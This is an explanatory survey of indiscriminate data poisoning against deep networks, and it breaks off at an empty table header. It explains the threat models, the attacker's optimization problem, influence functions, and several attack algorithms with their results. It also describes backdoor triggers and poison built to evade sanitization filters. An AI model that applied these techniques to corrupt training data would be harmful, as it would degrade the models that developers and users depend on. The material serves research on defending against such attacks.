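# Why indiscriminate data poisoning struggles against deep networks trained on large datasets

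## What indiscriminate poisoning is and how it is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data. Developers gather this data from sources they do not control, such as web pages and user uploads, so anyone who can write to one of these sources can influence the models later trained on it. In indiscriminate poisoning, also known as an availability attack, the attacker wants the trained model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, without targeting any particular ones. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of spammers who add harmless words to their messages so that a filter trained on them can no longer distinguish spam from legitimate mail.

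These attacks can do great harm to small, simple models. Attackers who control a few per cent of the training data have usually done much less harm to deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition and language systems. The reasons are still only partly understood.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. Its developers fit it to a training set, a collection of labelled examples, by adjusting the model's parameters (its internal numbers, or weights) to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the predictions match the labels. They then evaluate the model on a test set of labelled examples that they held out of training. Test accuracy is the percentage of these that the model classifies correctly, and test error is the percentage it misclassifies. The test examples have to be new because a large network can reproduce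 its training labels without learning much that applies to other examples.

### Three attacks on one classifier

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, illustrates the main kinds of attack with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. Each photograph can be pictured as a point on a plane, and training finds a line with stop signs on one side and speed-limit signs on the other.

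In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker adds training points that rotate the line separating the classes. Stop signs in general then fall on the wrong side, including signs the attacker has never seen, and test accuracy drops.

Targeted poisoning has the narrower aim of changing how the classifier labels one chosen input, such as a photograph of the stop sign at a certain junction. The attacker adds training examples that shift the decision boundary around that photograph, so that the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The classifier still labels other signs much as before, so test accuracy hardly changes.

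In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training photographs that contain a chosen pattern, called a trigger, and gives them all the same label. For example, the trigger might be a small sticker and the label "speed limit". The classifier learns to associate the sticker with that label, so it still recognizes a clean stop sign but classifies one with the sticker as a speed limit. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the input when the classifier is in use.

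The older name for indiscriminate poisoning, "availability attack", comes from computer security, where it means an attack that disrupts a system's normal service to legitimate users. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave normal service running and count as attacks on integrity instead. The two kinds of attack are also measured differently. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) scores label flipping, which it treats as the standard indiscriminate attack, by performance on clean test data, and adds a separate success rate for backdoors. A backdoor can succeed almost every time without changing test accuracy, so evidence that backdoors are easy to plant does not show that general accuracy is easy to destroy.

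### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) distinguishes two powers an attacker might have. With injection, the attacker adds new examples to a clean training set but cannot change the existing ones. This fits a developer who scrapes the public internet, where anyone can publish a page. With perturbation, the attacker slightly alters the existing examples, often all of them. Perturbation is the less realistic threat because an outsider would have to break into the developer's database. However, it suits people who want to alter their own pictures before publishing them so that nobody can usefully train on them, as in the literature on "unlearnable examples".

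Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. A label-flip attack mislabels some of the images without altering them, while a clean-label attack alters the images slightly and keeps labels that a human checker would accept.

Cinà and colleagues classify an attacker's knowledge by whether it covers the training data, the model and the test data. Knowledge of the model can include its architecture (how its layers fit together), its training procedure and its trained weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of this. That is seldom realistic, but it shows the worst that a defender could face. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, design poison against the surrogate and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. Most black-box poisoning attacks in the survey work this way.

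If the victim trains from scratch, the final weights do not yet exist when the attacker designs the poison. Even a white-box attacker has only the weights from training on clean data or from a trial run, and must predict the weights that the real run will produce.

Results are also suspect when the attacker knows the test data, because the attacker can tune the poison on the same examples that later measure the damage. This makes the attack look more effective than it is. Lu and colleagues distinguish a "training-only" attacker, who has the training data, the architecture and the training procedure, from a "perfect knowledge" attacker, who also has the test set. They assume a training-only attacker in their experiments, since companies often keep their test data private. The least informed attacker they consider has only the training data and can do little more than flip labels. They find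 such attacks weak and often useless against deep networks.

### Counting the poison

Papers give the attacker's budget in three ways that are easy to confuse. The poison ratio, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The poison share, λ, is the poisoned proportion of the whole mixed set. The poison count is simply how many poisoned examples there are. The first two convert by

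λ = ε / (1 + ε).

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Poisoning the full set at a ratio of 3% adds 1,500 images, which make up 2.9% of the resulting 51,500. The table also shows Dogfish, a much smaller set with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish.

| Poison ratio (ε) | Poison share (λ) | Poison count, 50,000 clean images | Poison count, 1,800 clean images |
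|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 500 | 18 |
| 3% | 2.91% | 1,500 | 54 |
| 10% | 9.09% | 5,000 | 180 |
| 100% | 50% | 50,000 | 1,800 |

The ratio and the share are nearly equal for small budgets, so confusing them does little harm, but they diverge for large ones. A ratio of 100%, for example, is a share of only 50%. Injection can never bring the share to 100%, because the clean examples remain in the set no matter how many poisoned ones are added. Perturbation can, if the attacker modifies every example.

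The same poisoning ratio can correspond to very different numbers of poisoned examples, even on a single dataset, depending on how the experimenters use the data. Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images for other purposes, which leaves 35,000. Their 3% is therefore 1,050 poisoned images, rather than the 1,500 it would be for the full training set.

A budget also needs a rule about what the poisoned examples may look like. Suya and colleagues write this into their definition of the best possible attack. Let D be the clean training set, P the poison and C the set of permitted examples. The attacker looks for the P that

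maximizes the error on fresh clean data of the model trained on D ∪ P, subject to |P| ≤ ε·|D| and P ⊆ C.

For images, C might require every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, as in an ordinary picture. If the developer filters out suspicious examples before training, C shrinks to the examples that pass the filter. A result at "3% poison" is hard to interpret without knowing C, because a few inputs with impossibly large values could change a model much more than the same number of plausible ones.

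### Retraining and comparing

To find out how much harm a set of poison does, researchers play both sides. Lu and colleagues lay out the procedure as follows.

1. Train the victim model on clean data and record its test accuracy.
2. Design the poison, using the training data and a separate validation set to estimate the damage. The test set stays untouched.
3. Discard the trained model and train a new one from scratch on the clean and poisoned examples together, with the same settings as in step 1.
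4. Measure test accuracy again and subtract.

The damage is the drop in the model's accuracy, measured in percentage points, so a fall from 95% to 90% is a loss of five points. The attacker must choose the poison before the new model starts training and cannot adjust it during training.

Identical training settings matter because a model trained for too few steps scores badly with or without poison, and a careless experimenter could attribute the shortfall to the attack. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) train until the model stops improving and use the same random seed for every attack they compare, so all the retrained models start from the same weights. The remaining noise is small. When the same researchers repeated their main attack three times in 2022, the standard deviation of the accuracy loss stayed below a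 tenth of a point on every model they tried.

Earlier studies were less uniform, and some used smaller training sets, in one case only 100 handwritten digits, which reduces computation. Lu and colleagues argue for using the full training set, partly because slow methods can look practical when there are only three points to poison.

Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective if the error it adds exceeds the poison ratio. At 3% poison, an attack that raises error by two percentage points has failed, while one that raises it by 20 has done several times more harm than the poison ratio would suggest.

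### What 3% of poison did to convex classifiers

By that measure, the best-known results on simple models show large effects. These models are convex, meaning that their training loss, plotted against the parameters, is shaped like a single bowl. Training reaches the bottom of the bowl from any starting point, and the attacker can calculate fairly well how extra examples will shift the bottom. Examples include logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which both separate classes with a flat boundary.

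Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones to the training sets of such classifiers. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on detecting spam in Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

The defender in these experiments filtered out anomalous-looking examples before training, so the poisoned examples had to get past the filter. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks that evaded a broad range of filters, including common ones that remove examples based on their nearest neighbours or on how badly the model fits them. Many older attacks, which were designed without a defence in mind, failed against the same filters.

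Not all convex classifiers are this fragile. Suya and colleagues ran the strongest available attacks, at 3% poisoning, against linear support vector machines with no defence. The attacks added under four percentage points of error on telling handwritten ones from sevens or sixes from nines, about nine points on Dogfish, and over 30 on Enron. They attribute much of the difference to the data. A few poisoned points cannot move the boundary far enough to matter when the classes are far apart, each class is tightly clustered, and the attacker has little choice of which points to add.

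This complicates any comparison between a spam filter and an image network, because their data differ as well as their models. It may also be relevant to deep networks themselves, which transform their inputs into internal features before classifying them. *What Distributions are Robust to Poisoning Attacks?* (Suya, 2023) describes preliminary experiments in which a linear classifier distinguished trucks from ships using features from a deep network. The longer the deep network had trained, the better its features became and the harder the linear classifier was to poison.

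Deep networks have generally lost far less accuracy than the Enron classifier at the same 3% poisoning rate. An attack by Lu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, by 5.54 percentage points on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack by the same researchers a year later lowered it by 13.73 points.

There are several possible explanations for why indiscriminate poisoning struggles against deep networks. Effective poison may exist but be too hard to compute. It may also be that no permitted poison within the attacker's budget can produce the damaged model the attacker wants. A network with spare capacity may memorize the poisoned examples without changing its other predictions, or the clean examples may outweigh the poison. Attackers may also prefer less noticeable attacks, because a developer who checks test accuracy would notice the loss.

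## Why attackers cannot easily compute how poison changes a deep network

To design poison, an attacker has to predict what a model will learn from the poisoned training set. A short formula predicts this well for convex classifiers but is unreliable for deep networks, and the alternatives take a lot of computation. The accuracy losses in most experiments might therefore be small because the attackers could not find good poison, even though it existed.

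### One optimization inside another

As before, D is the clean training set and P the poison. Let V be the attacker's validation set, and write L(S; θ) for the average loss, on a set S, of a model with parameters θ. The attacker looks for the P that

maximizes L(V; θ\*(P)), where θ\*(P) minimizes L(D ∪ P; θ),

while staying within the budget and the set C of permitted examples. Loss stands in for error here because error changes in jumps, whenever a prediction flips, and so gives the attacker no slope to follow. This is a bilevel problem: the attacker's objective depends on the solution of the developer's own optimization. Even to score one candidate P, the attacker has to train a model.

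Random search is hopeless at this size. The 1,050 poisoned CIFAR-10 images of Lu and colleagues have 3,072 pixel values each, which makes more than three million numbers to choose. The attacker needs a gradient, which lists how the validation loss would respond to a small increase in each of those numbers. But L(V; θ) contains only the validation examples and the parameters. If the attacker holds θ fixed and changes a poisoned pixel, the validation loss stays exactly where it was, so the direct gradient is zero. The pixel matters only through training, and the chain rule makes this explicit:

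dL/dP = (∂L/∂θ) · (dθ\*/dP).

The attacker can compute the first factor with backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in ordinary training. The second factor is how the trained parameters shift when the poison changes. To compute it, the attacker must differentiate through the training process.

Convexity simplifies only the developer's half of the problem. Koh and colleagues describe the whole problem as non-convex and intractable to solve exactly, even for their linear classifiers. They also prove that, if the permitted region for each class is convex, an attacker of a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression needs only two distinct poisoned points, one per class and copied as often as needed, to produce any model that a larger variety of points could. The attacker then has two positions to optimize instead of hundreds. The proof relies on the linear form of the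 classifier, so it does not carry over to deep networks.

### How the optimum responds to a little poison

The formula for convex models comes from robust statistics, where it goes by the name of influence function. Let J(θ) be the average loss on the clean data and θ(0) the parameters that minimize it. Now add a poisoned example z with a small weight ε, so that the developer minimizes

J(θ) + ε·ℓ(z; θ),

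where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on z. One poisoned example beside n clean ones has weight 1/n, and εn copies of it have weight ε, so ε is still the poison ratio. At the new minimum θ(ε) the slope is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε·∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H·θ′(0) + g = 0, and therefore θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient of the poisoned example's loss at the clean optimum. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the clean loss curves in each direction. The poison pushes the parameters along −g, and they move furthest in directions where the clean loss is flat. If v is the gradient of the validation loss, the damage, meaning the increase in that loss, is roughly −ε vᵀH⁻¹g. The attacker can differentiate this expression with respect to the features of z, move z in the direction that increases the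 damage, retrain and repeat.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the clean loss is ½h(θ − 2)², which has its minimum at θ = 2 and curvature h, and the loss on the poisoned example is ½(θ − 12)². The gradient g of the poisoned example's loss at θ = 2 is −10, so the formula predicts a shift of 10ε/h. Setting the slope of the combined loss to zero gives the exact shift, 10ε/(h + ε). At 3% poison, the predicted and exact shifts compare as follows.

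| Curvature of the clean loss (h) | Predicted shift in θ | Exact shift in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 |

With strong curvature, the prediction is within 3% of the truth. With a curvature of only h = 0.01, the formula predicts that θ will be 32, far past the value of 12 that would fit the poisoned example perfectly. With no curvature, the formula divides by zero, but the model's θ still moves to 12, because the clean loss doesn't depend on θ.

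### Where the derivation fails in a deep network

The derivation assumed that the clean loss has a single minimum. But an overparameterized network, which has enough capacity to fit every training example, has many parameter settings with almost equally low training loss. The initial weights and the order of the examples determine which of these settings training reaches. The influence formula describes a small shift in one minimum, whereas a developer who retrains from scratch may reach a different one. θ\*(P) then depends on the random seed as well as the poison.

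H can be inverted only if every direction has some curvature, and deep networks have many flat directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), this has the same effect as penalizing the distance between the new parameters and the old ones. The damped formula therefore describes a network that stays close to where it was. The size of H is another obstacle. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that the time to invert H grows with the cube of the number of parameters and the memory with the square. For the network of about 450,000 parameters that they attacked, H would have some 200 billion entries and occupy about 800 gigabytes at four bytes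 per entry. Iterative methods can approximate H⁻¹g without storing H, but they introduce further error.

The derivation also assumes that the slope is zero at the end of training. Developers often stop before the slope reaches zero, to save computation or avoid overfitting. If someone then removes an example from the training set and trains the network further, part of the resulting change comes from the extra training.

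Finally, the formula is a straight-line approximation for very small ε. One example among 50,000 is a small change, but an indiscriminate attacker adds hundreds or thousands of examples and wants the change to be large. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this approximation in a small network rose sharply as they removed more of the training data.

### How well influence estimates predict retraining

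In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested the formula on networks of increasing size. After training a network, they estimated how removing each of several training examples would change the loss on a chosen test example, then retrained without each example in turn to measure the actual change. They scored the estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the effects matches the actual order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

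The network trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, was small enough to calculate H exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that adds curvature, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks did worse too. Since H was exact, approximate inversion cannot explain these failures.

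They trained the larger networks both with and without weight decay. When they used it, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters, 0.26 for ResNet-18 and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.42 for ResNet-18 and 0.36 for ResNet-50. But ResNet-18 reached 0.69 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, and the choice of test image often made a large difference.

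On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Retraining was a poor standard of comparison here, because extra training alone can change the loss by an amount that easily hides the effect of one missing image. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes over the full data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679.

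Bae and colleagues accepted that influence estimates match retraining poorly and investigated what they match instead. They compared the estimates with three other ways to measure the effect of deleting a training example: retraining from the original random weights (a cold start), continuing training from the trained weights (a warm start), and the proximal Bregman response function, which they introduced. To compute this function, they start from the trained network and remove the example's influence while penalizing changes to the network's weights and to its predictions on the training data. The table gives the correlations on MNIST between the change in test loss estimated by influence and the change measured in each of these three ways.

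| Network | Cold start | Warm start | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues used only 20 deletions per network, so the exact values in the first two columns mean little, but they are clearly different from those in the third. They conclude that the estimates accurately approximate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the mismatch, while the straight-line approximation and the inexact inversion caused much less.

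This helps someone who wants to find mislabelled training examples, since that task does not depend on exact retraining, but it helps an indiscriminate attacker much less. Bae and colleagues list data poisoning among the uses that remain valid, but in the attacks they cite, only a linear classifier was trained, in one case on features from a frozen network. When a developer trains a deep network from scratch, its predictions and weights can change freely, whereas the proximal response keeps them nearly fixed.

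More recent work has extended influence estimates to language models by approximating H with less computation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed every sentence that contained a given property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained a second model on the rest to check that the first had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether the influence estimates ranked the removed sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the method, the model's size and the property.

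Finding relevant sentences in an existing corpus is easier than inventing damaging ones. Sindlinger and colleagues also rescale the gradients to unit length so a few extreme ones do not dominate the ranking. This discards the predicted size of each effect, which an attacker would need to tell slight harm from serious harm.

### Differentiating through the training steps

An attacker can do without H⁻¹ by treating training as what it is, a long sequence of small updates, and differentiating through the sequence. This is known as unrolling. It does not require a unique minimum or a finished training run. Muñoz-González and colleagues used it in 2017 for their back-gradient attack, which they presented as the first to poison a deep network with all its layers in training. The attack optimizes one poisoned example at a time and keeps its label fixed:

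1. Train the network for T steps on the clean and poisoned data.
2. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back through the steps from last to first, adding up how the poisoned example's features affected the final parameters through each update.
4. Use the total as the gradient for those features, change them so as to raise the validation loss, and train again.

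The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, and storing them all, along with the intermediate results, quickly becomes impractical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the most direct version would take terabytes even for a toy MNIST model. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the storage by running training in reverse, undoing each update to recover the earlier parameters. This saves memory but loses accuracy. Undoing an update exactly requires the gradient at the earlier parameters, which they no longer have, so they use the gradient at the later ones. Engstrom and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent is not reversible and that reversing it causes numerical problems.

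Muñoz-González and colleagues also kept T short, at 200 steps for their small neural network and between 60 and 100 for linear models. With so few steps, an attacker misses slow effects. In the one-parameter example, T steps of size η from the clean optimum produce only a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ of the response that the influence formula predicts. With η = 0.1 and T = 200, they produce nearly all of the response when h = 1, but only 18% when h = 0.01. The attacker therefore sees the smallest share of the response in flat directions, which are also the ones that make H hard to invert.

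The attack worked on small models. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled about 15% of the data could raise the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and the error of a network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25%. But the attack had no significant effect on the 450,000-parameter convolutional network when 10 poisoned images were added to 1,000 clean images of three MNIST digits. The same number of poisoned images raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. The paper describes this experiment as a proof of concept, and ten poisoned images are too few to show much about larger attacks.

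Lu and colleagues later ran the back-gradient attack at 3% poison on 42,000 MNIST training images, which meant optimizing 1,260 poisoned images one after another. Logistic regression lost 2.53 points of accuracy after 27 hours. A small convolutional network lost 0.09 points after 2,153 hours, or about 90 days. The team's own attack, total gradient descent ascent, did more damage in far less time by generating the poison in batches.

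### The zero-sum simplification

A different way round the difficulty is to change the attacker's objective. Suppose the attacker tries to raise the developer's training loss instead of the validation loss:

maximize over P the minimum over θ of L(D ∪ P; θ).

The attacker and the developer now compete over the same quantity, the training loss, so the game is zero-sum. This makes the gradient easy to compute. At the developer's minimum, small changes in θ do not alter the training loss to first order, so the term containing dθ\*/dP is zero. The attacker can hold the trained parameters fixed, adjust the poison to raise its loss, retrain the model and repeat.

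But the training loss includes the loss on the poisoned examples, which can be high without making the model worse on clean data. In the one-parameter example with h = 1 and 3% poison, the minimized total is 1.46 above its clean value, and only 0.04 of that is extra loss on clean data. The other 97% of the increase is loss on the poison. This doesn't weaken the attack in so simple a model, because moving the poisoned point further away raises both parts. In a flexible network, the loss on the poison can rise without the loss on clean data rising too. An image with an arbitrary label, for example, may have a high loss until the network learns to fit it, without affecting anything else. A network able to fit every example can also bring the total close to zero whatever the attacker adds.

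Lu and colleagues tested this min-max attack at 3% poison on MNIST. It lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points, slightly more than the back-gradient attack did, but the convolutional network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points. Koh and colleagues had already improved the objective for linear models. They first chose a bad set of parameters, called decoy parameters, and then restricted the poison to examples that those parameters fit well. They found the decoys by training on many flipped labels. Lu and colleagues argue that this is a poor source of decoys for deep networks, which resist label flipping. The improved attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

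### Failing to find poison and proving that none exists

These failed attacks give only a lower bound on the damage that 3% of poison could do, because a better search might find more effective poison within the same budget. Showing that no effective poison exists would require an argument that covers every permitted P, not just those the attacks tried.

Engstrom and colleagues provide the best evidence that the distinction matters. They compute the exact gradient through a whole training run. They save the parameters at a few points and rerun training from the nearest earlier one whenever the backward pass needs a state in between, instead of storing or reversing every step. The number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They must fix the data order and all other randomness so that a rerun reproduces the original exactly.

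With standard training routines, exact gradients were often infinite or otherwise useless, because tiny changes in the data abruptly changed the trained network. Engstrom and colleagues therefore made the surrogate network respond more smoothly, for example by averaging neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum, as is usual, and by scaling down the final output.

Engstrom and colleagues then let the attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, with poisoned images whose pixel values stayed within the normal range. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Under the same limits, the strongest earlier attack, by Lu, Kamath and Yu, lowered accuracy by less than one point. It had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points in its creators' own experiments, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit on pixel values.

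The poison still worked when Engstrom and colleagues tested it on networks with new random weights and reshuffled data, so the dependence on the seed that makes influence estimates unreliable did not protect the victim. The poison also lowered the accuracy of a standard network, without the smoothing changes, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

A loss of 14 points is more than five times the percentage of poison. The linear classifiers in the previous section lost about three times the poison ratio on Dogfish and at least seven times on Enron, so this deep network was about as fragile as some convex models. The comparison is rough because Engstrom and colleagues replaced clean images, whereas the earlier experiments added to them. Their attacker could also alter labels as well as pixels, and their victim trained for only 12 passes over the data. Still, networks of this kind had looked robust to bounded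 poison mainly because earlier attackers had searched badly. It is unknown whether that holds for much larger training sets. Engstrom and colleagues computed such gradients for models with up to two billion parameters, but used the large models to select good training data and tested accuracy-degrading poison only on CIFAR-10.

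## Generating many poison points at once

The back-gradient attack took about 1.7 hours to make each poisoned digit against the convolutional network, so poisoning 10% of the data instead of 3% would have taken more than three times as long. The attacker also could not design the images to work together, because the attack finished the early ones before starting the later ones.

A generator avoids both problems. It is a neural network that takes clean images or random noise as input and outputs poisoned images. If φ stands for its parameters, the attacker optimizes φ instead of the pixels, and the chain rule gains a factor:

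dL/dφ = (dL/dP) · (dP/dφ).

Backpropagation computes the second factor. Each update to φ changes every poisoned image at once, and φ is the same size whether the generator makes 1,000 images or 50,000, but the attacker can no longer adjust each image separately. The first factor is as hard to compute as before, because it still depends on how the trained victim responds to the poison.

### An autoencoder in place of pixel-by-pixel search

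Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, started with a simple but slow way to estimate gradients. They slightly changed the pixel values of a poisoned image one at a time and measured how each change affected the victim's loss on clean images. One gradient for a CIFAR-10 image took 3,072 trials.

Their faster method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. In each round, the autoencoder outputs a poisoned image, the victim takes a training step on it, and the attacker measures the victim's loss on a group of clean images. The attacker then updates the autoencoder with the gradient of that loss, weighted by how much the loss has changed since the previous round. This update is a heuristic because the gradient measures how the loss responds to changes in the clean images, not the poisoned one.

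With groups of 1,000 clean images, the autoencoder took 14 seconds on average to produce a CIFAR-10 poison, while the slow method took 57 minutes. Both lowered the victim's accuracy from 71% to about 21%. On MNIST, the autoencoder was 89 times faster but did less damage, leaving the victim with 17% accuracy instead of 9%.

A single image could do this much harm only because Yang and colleagues updated an already trained victim model on that image alone, with no clean examples to offset its effect on the weights. They expected continued retraining of larger networks to weaken the attack. The test resembles how a device keeps learning from new inputs, but it is very different from training from scratch on a mix of clean and poisoned data, so the gain in speed is a more useful result than the damage from one image.

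The poisoned images also had a much higher loss than clean ones, so a developer could detect them by monitoring the loss.

### pGAN and the price of realism

Muñoz-González and several new co-authors built a generator that tries to avoid detection. They started from the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from genuine ones. Their version, called pGAN, adds the victim's classifier as a third player. As Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, define it, the generator minimizes

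α·V + (1 − α)·W.

V measures how well the discriminator separates poison from genuine data, and W is the negative of the classifier's training loss. The discriminator is trained to increase V and the classifier to increase W. The generator is trained only to produce realistic images when α = 1, and only to raise the classifier's loss when α = 0.

pGAN relies on the zero-sum simplification, so it can reward poison that has a high loss but does no other harm. The discriminator makes this less of a problem by ruling out images unlike any genuine one.

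The main experiment used 1,000 training images of threes and fives. The attacker replaced genuine fives with generated images labelled "five", many of which looked partly like threes. The developer filtered out anomalous images before training. At α = 0.1, replacing 400 of the 500 fives, or 40% of the training set, raised test error only from 2.5% to just over 12%. Larger values of α did less damage. For α of 0.1 or more, the filter removed a smaller proportion of the poison than of the genuine images, so it was little help to the developer.

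When poison makes up little of the training data, it hardly affects the classifier, so the generator learns mainly to produce points that the discriminator classifies as genuine. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recommend training the generator with a large share of poison even if the attacker will inject only a little.

pGAN was much better at causing one particular kind of mistake. In a test on all ten digits with 4% poison, the proportion of threes that the classifier read as fives rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while overall error rose only slightly.

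Generators can also perturb every image in a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that networks trained on images perturbed by one such generator, DeepConfuse, reached only 31% accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, that setting leaves no clean images to counteract the poison.

### The attacker as leader

In their 2022 attack, Lu and colleagues kept the generator but returned to the harder objective, the loss on validation data. They describe the same bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the learner follows by training on it.

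Write f for the training loss L(D ∪ P; θ) and ℓ for the validation loss L(V; θ). The total gradient of ℓ with respect to the poison is

−(∂²f/∂P∂θ) · (∂²f/∂θ²)⁻¹ · (∂ℓ/∂θ).

An attacker who differentiates the influence formula with respect to the poison gets the same expression, in which the only new factor is the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂P∂θ. This factor measures how a change in the poison alters the training gradient. The new attack therefore depends on the same unreliable Hessian, but it recalculates the expression as the learner trains on the poison instead of extrapolating once from the clean model. Conjugate gradient, an iterative method, approximates the product of the last two factors without storing the Hessian.

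The one-parameter example shows why the learner's parameter θ has to be updated along with the poisoned point. Let the poisoned point be at p, so that f = ½h(θ − 2)² + ½ε(θ − p)², and let the validation loss be ½(θ − 2)². The total gradient with respect to p is then ε(θ − 2)/(h + ε). At the clean optimum, θ = 2, this gradient is zero, so it gives the attacker no direction in which to move p. Once the learner has trained on a poisoned point above 2, θ rises, the gradient becomes positive and the attacker can push p further out.

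The full attack, total gradient descent ascent, works as follows.

1. Train the generator as an autoencoder to reproduce clean images, and train the classifier on clean data until it converges.
2. Feed some of the training images and their labels to the generator, which alters the images. The labels stay the same.
3. Update the generator by one step up the total gradient.
4. Update the classifier by 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data.
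5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then measure the damage by retraining from scratch.

When Lu and colleagues skipped step 4, a three-layer network lost only 0.02 points of accuracy on MNIST, compared with 1.50 for the full attack. Reversing the balance to 20 attacker steps per learner step increased the accuracy drop to 1.71 points but took ten times as much computation.

Skipping the generator's pretraining reduced the damage to a convolutional network from 1.11 points to 0.41. Lu and colleagues conclude that poison must resemble clean data to work. But pretraining also gives the optimizer a better starting point, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

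They also reversed the order of play, so that the learner moved first and the attacker second. The convolutional network then lost 0.47 points instead of 1.11, and the three-layer network lost 1.06 instead of 1.50. Logistic regression hardly benefited, losing 2.56 points instead of 2.79. The original order is more realistic, because a developer who trains on whatever data has arrived normally moves second.

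### Results at 3% poison

The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, with the time taken to design the poison in brackets. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 (0 h) | 0.05 (0 h) | 0.01 (0 h) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | −0.42 (63 h) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.06 (246 h) |
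| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) |
| Total gradient descent ascent | 2.79 (1.1 h) | 1.50 (15 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

On the convolutional network, the new attack did 12 times as much damage as back-gradient in under 4% of the time. A larger poison budget would not have slowed it down. On logistic regression, it did only as much damage as the improved min-max attack, but it was much faster.

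Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-10. A small convolutional network lost 4.29 points and ResNet-18 lost 5.54, compared with 0.45 and 0.16 under label flipping. Lu and colleagues also adapted MetaPoison, a targeted attack that differentiates through two training steps at a time, and it lowered accuracy by 1.13 and 2.05 points. The generator attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. To make it feasible, they split the data into eight parts and attacked each separately, which lost some of the coordination that a single generator allows.

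Suya and colleagues consider an attack effective if it adds more error than the poison ratio. By that standard, the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 but failed on MNIST, even against logistic regression. A deep network on CIFAR-10 lost about twice as many accuracy points as a linear model on MNIST, which is further evidence that the dataset matters as well as the model.

Lu and colleagues also tested poison designed on one MNIST model against the other two. In the table below, each row is a surrogate, the model used to design the poison, and each column is a victim, the model attacked with it.

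| Surrogate model | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
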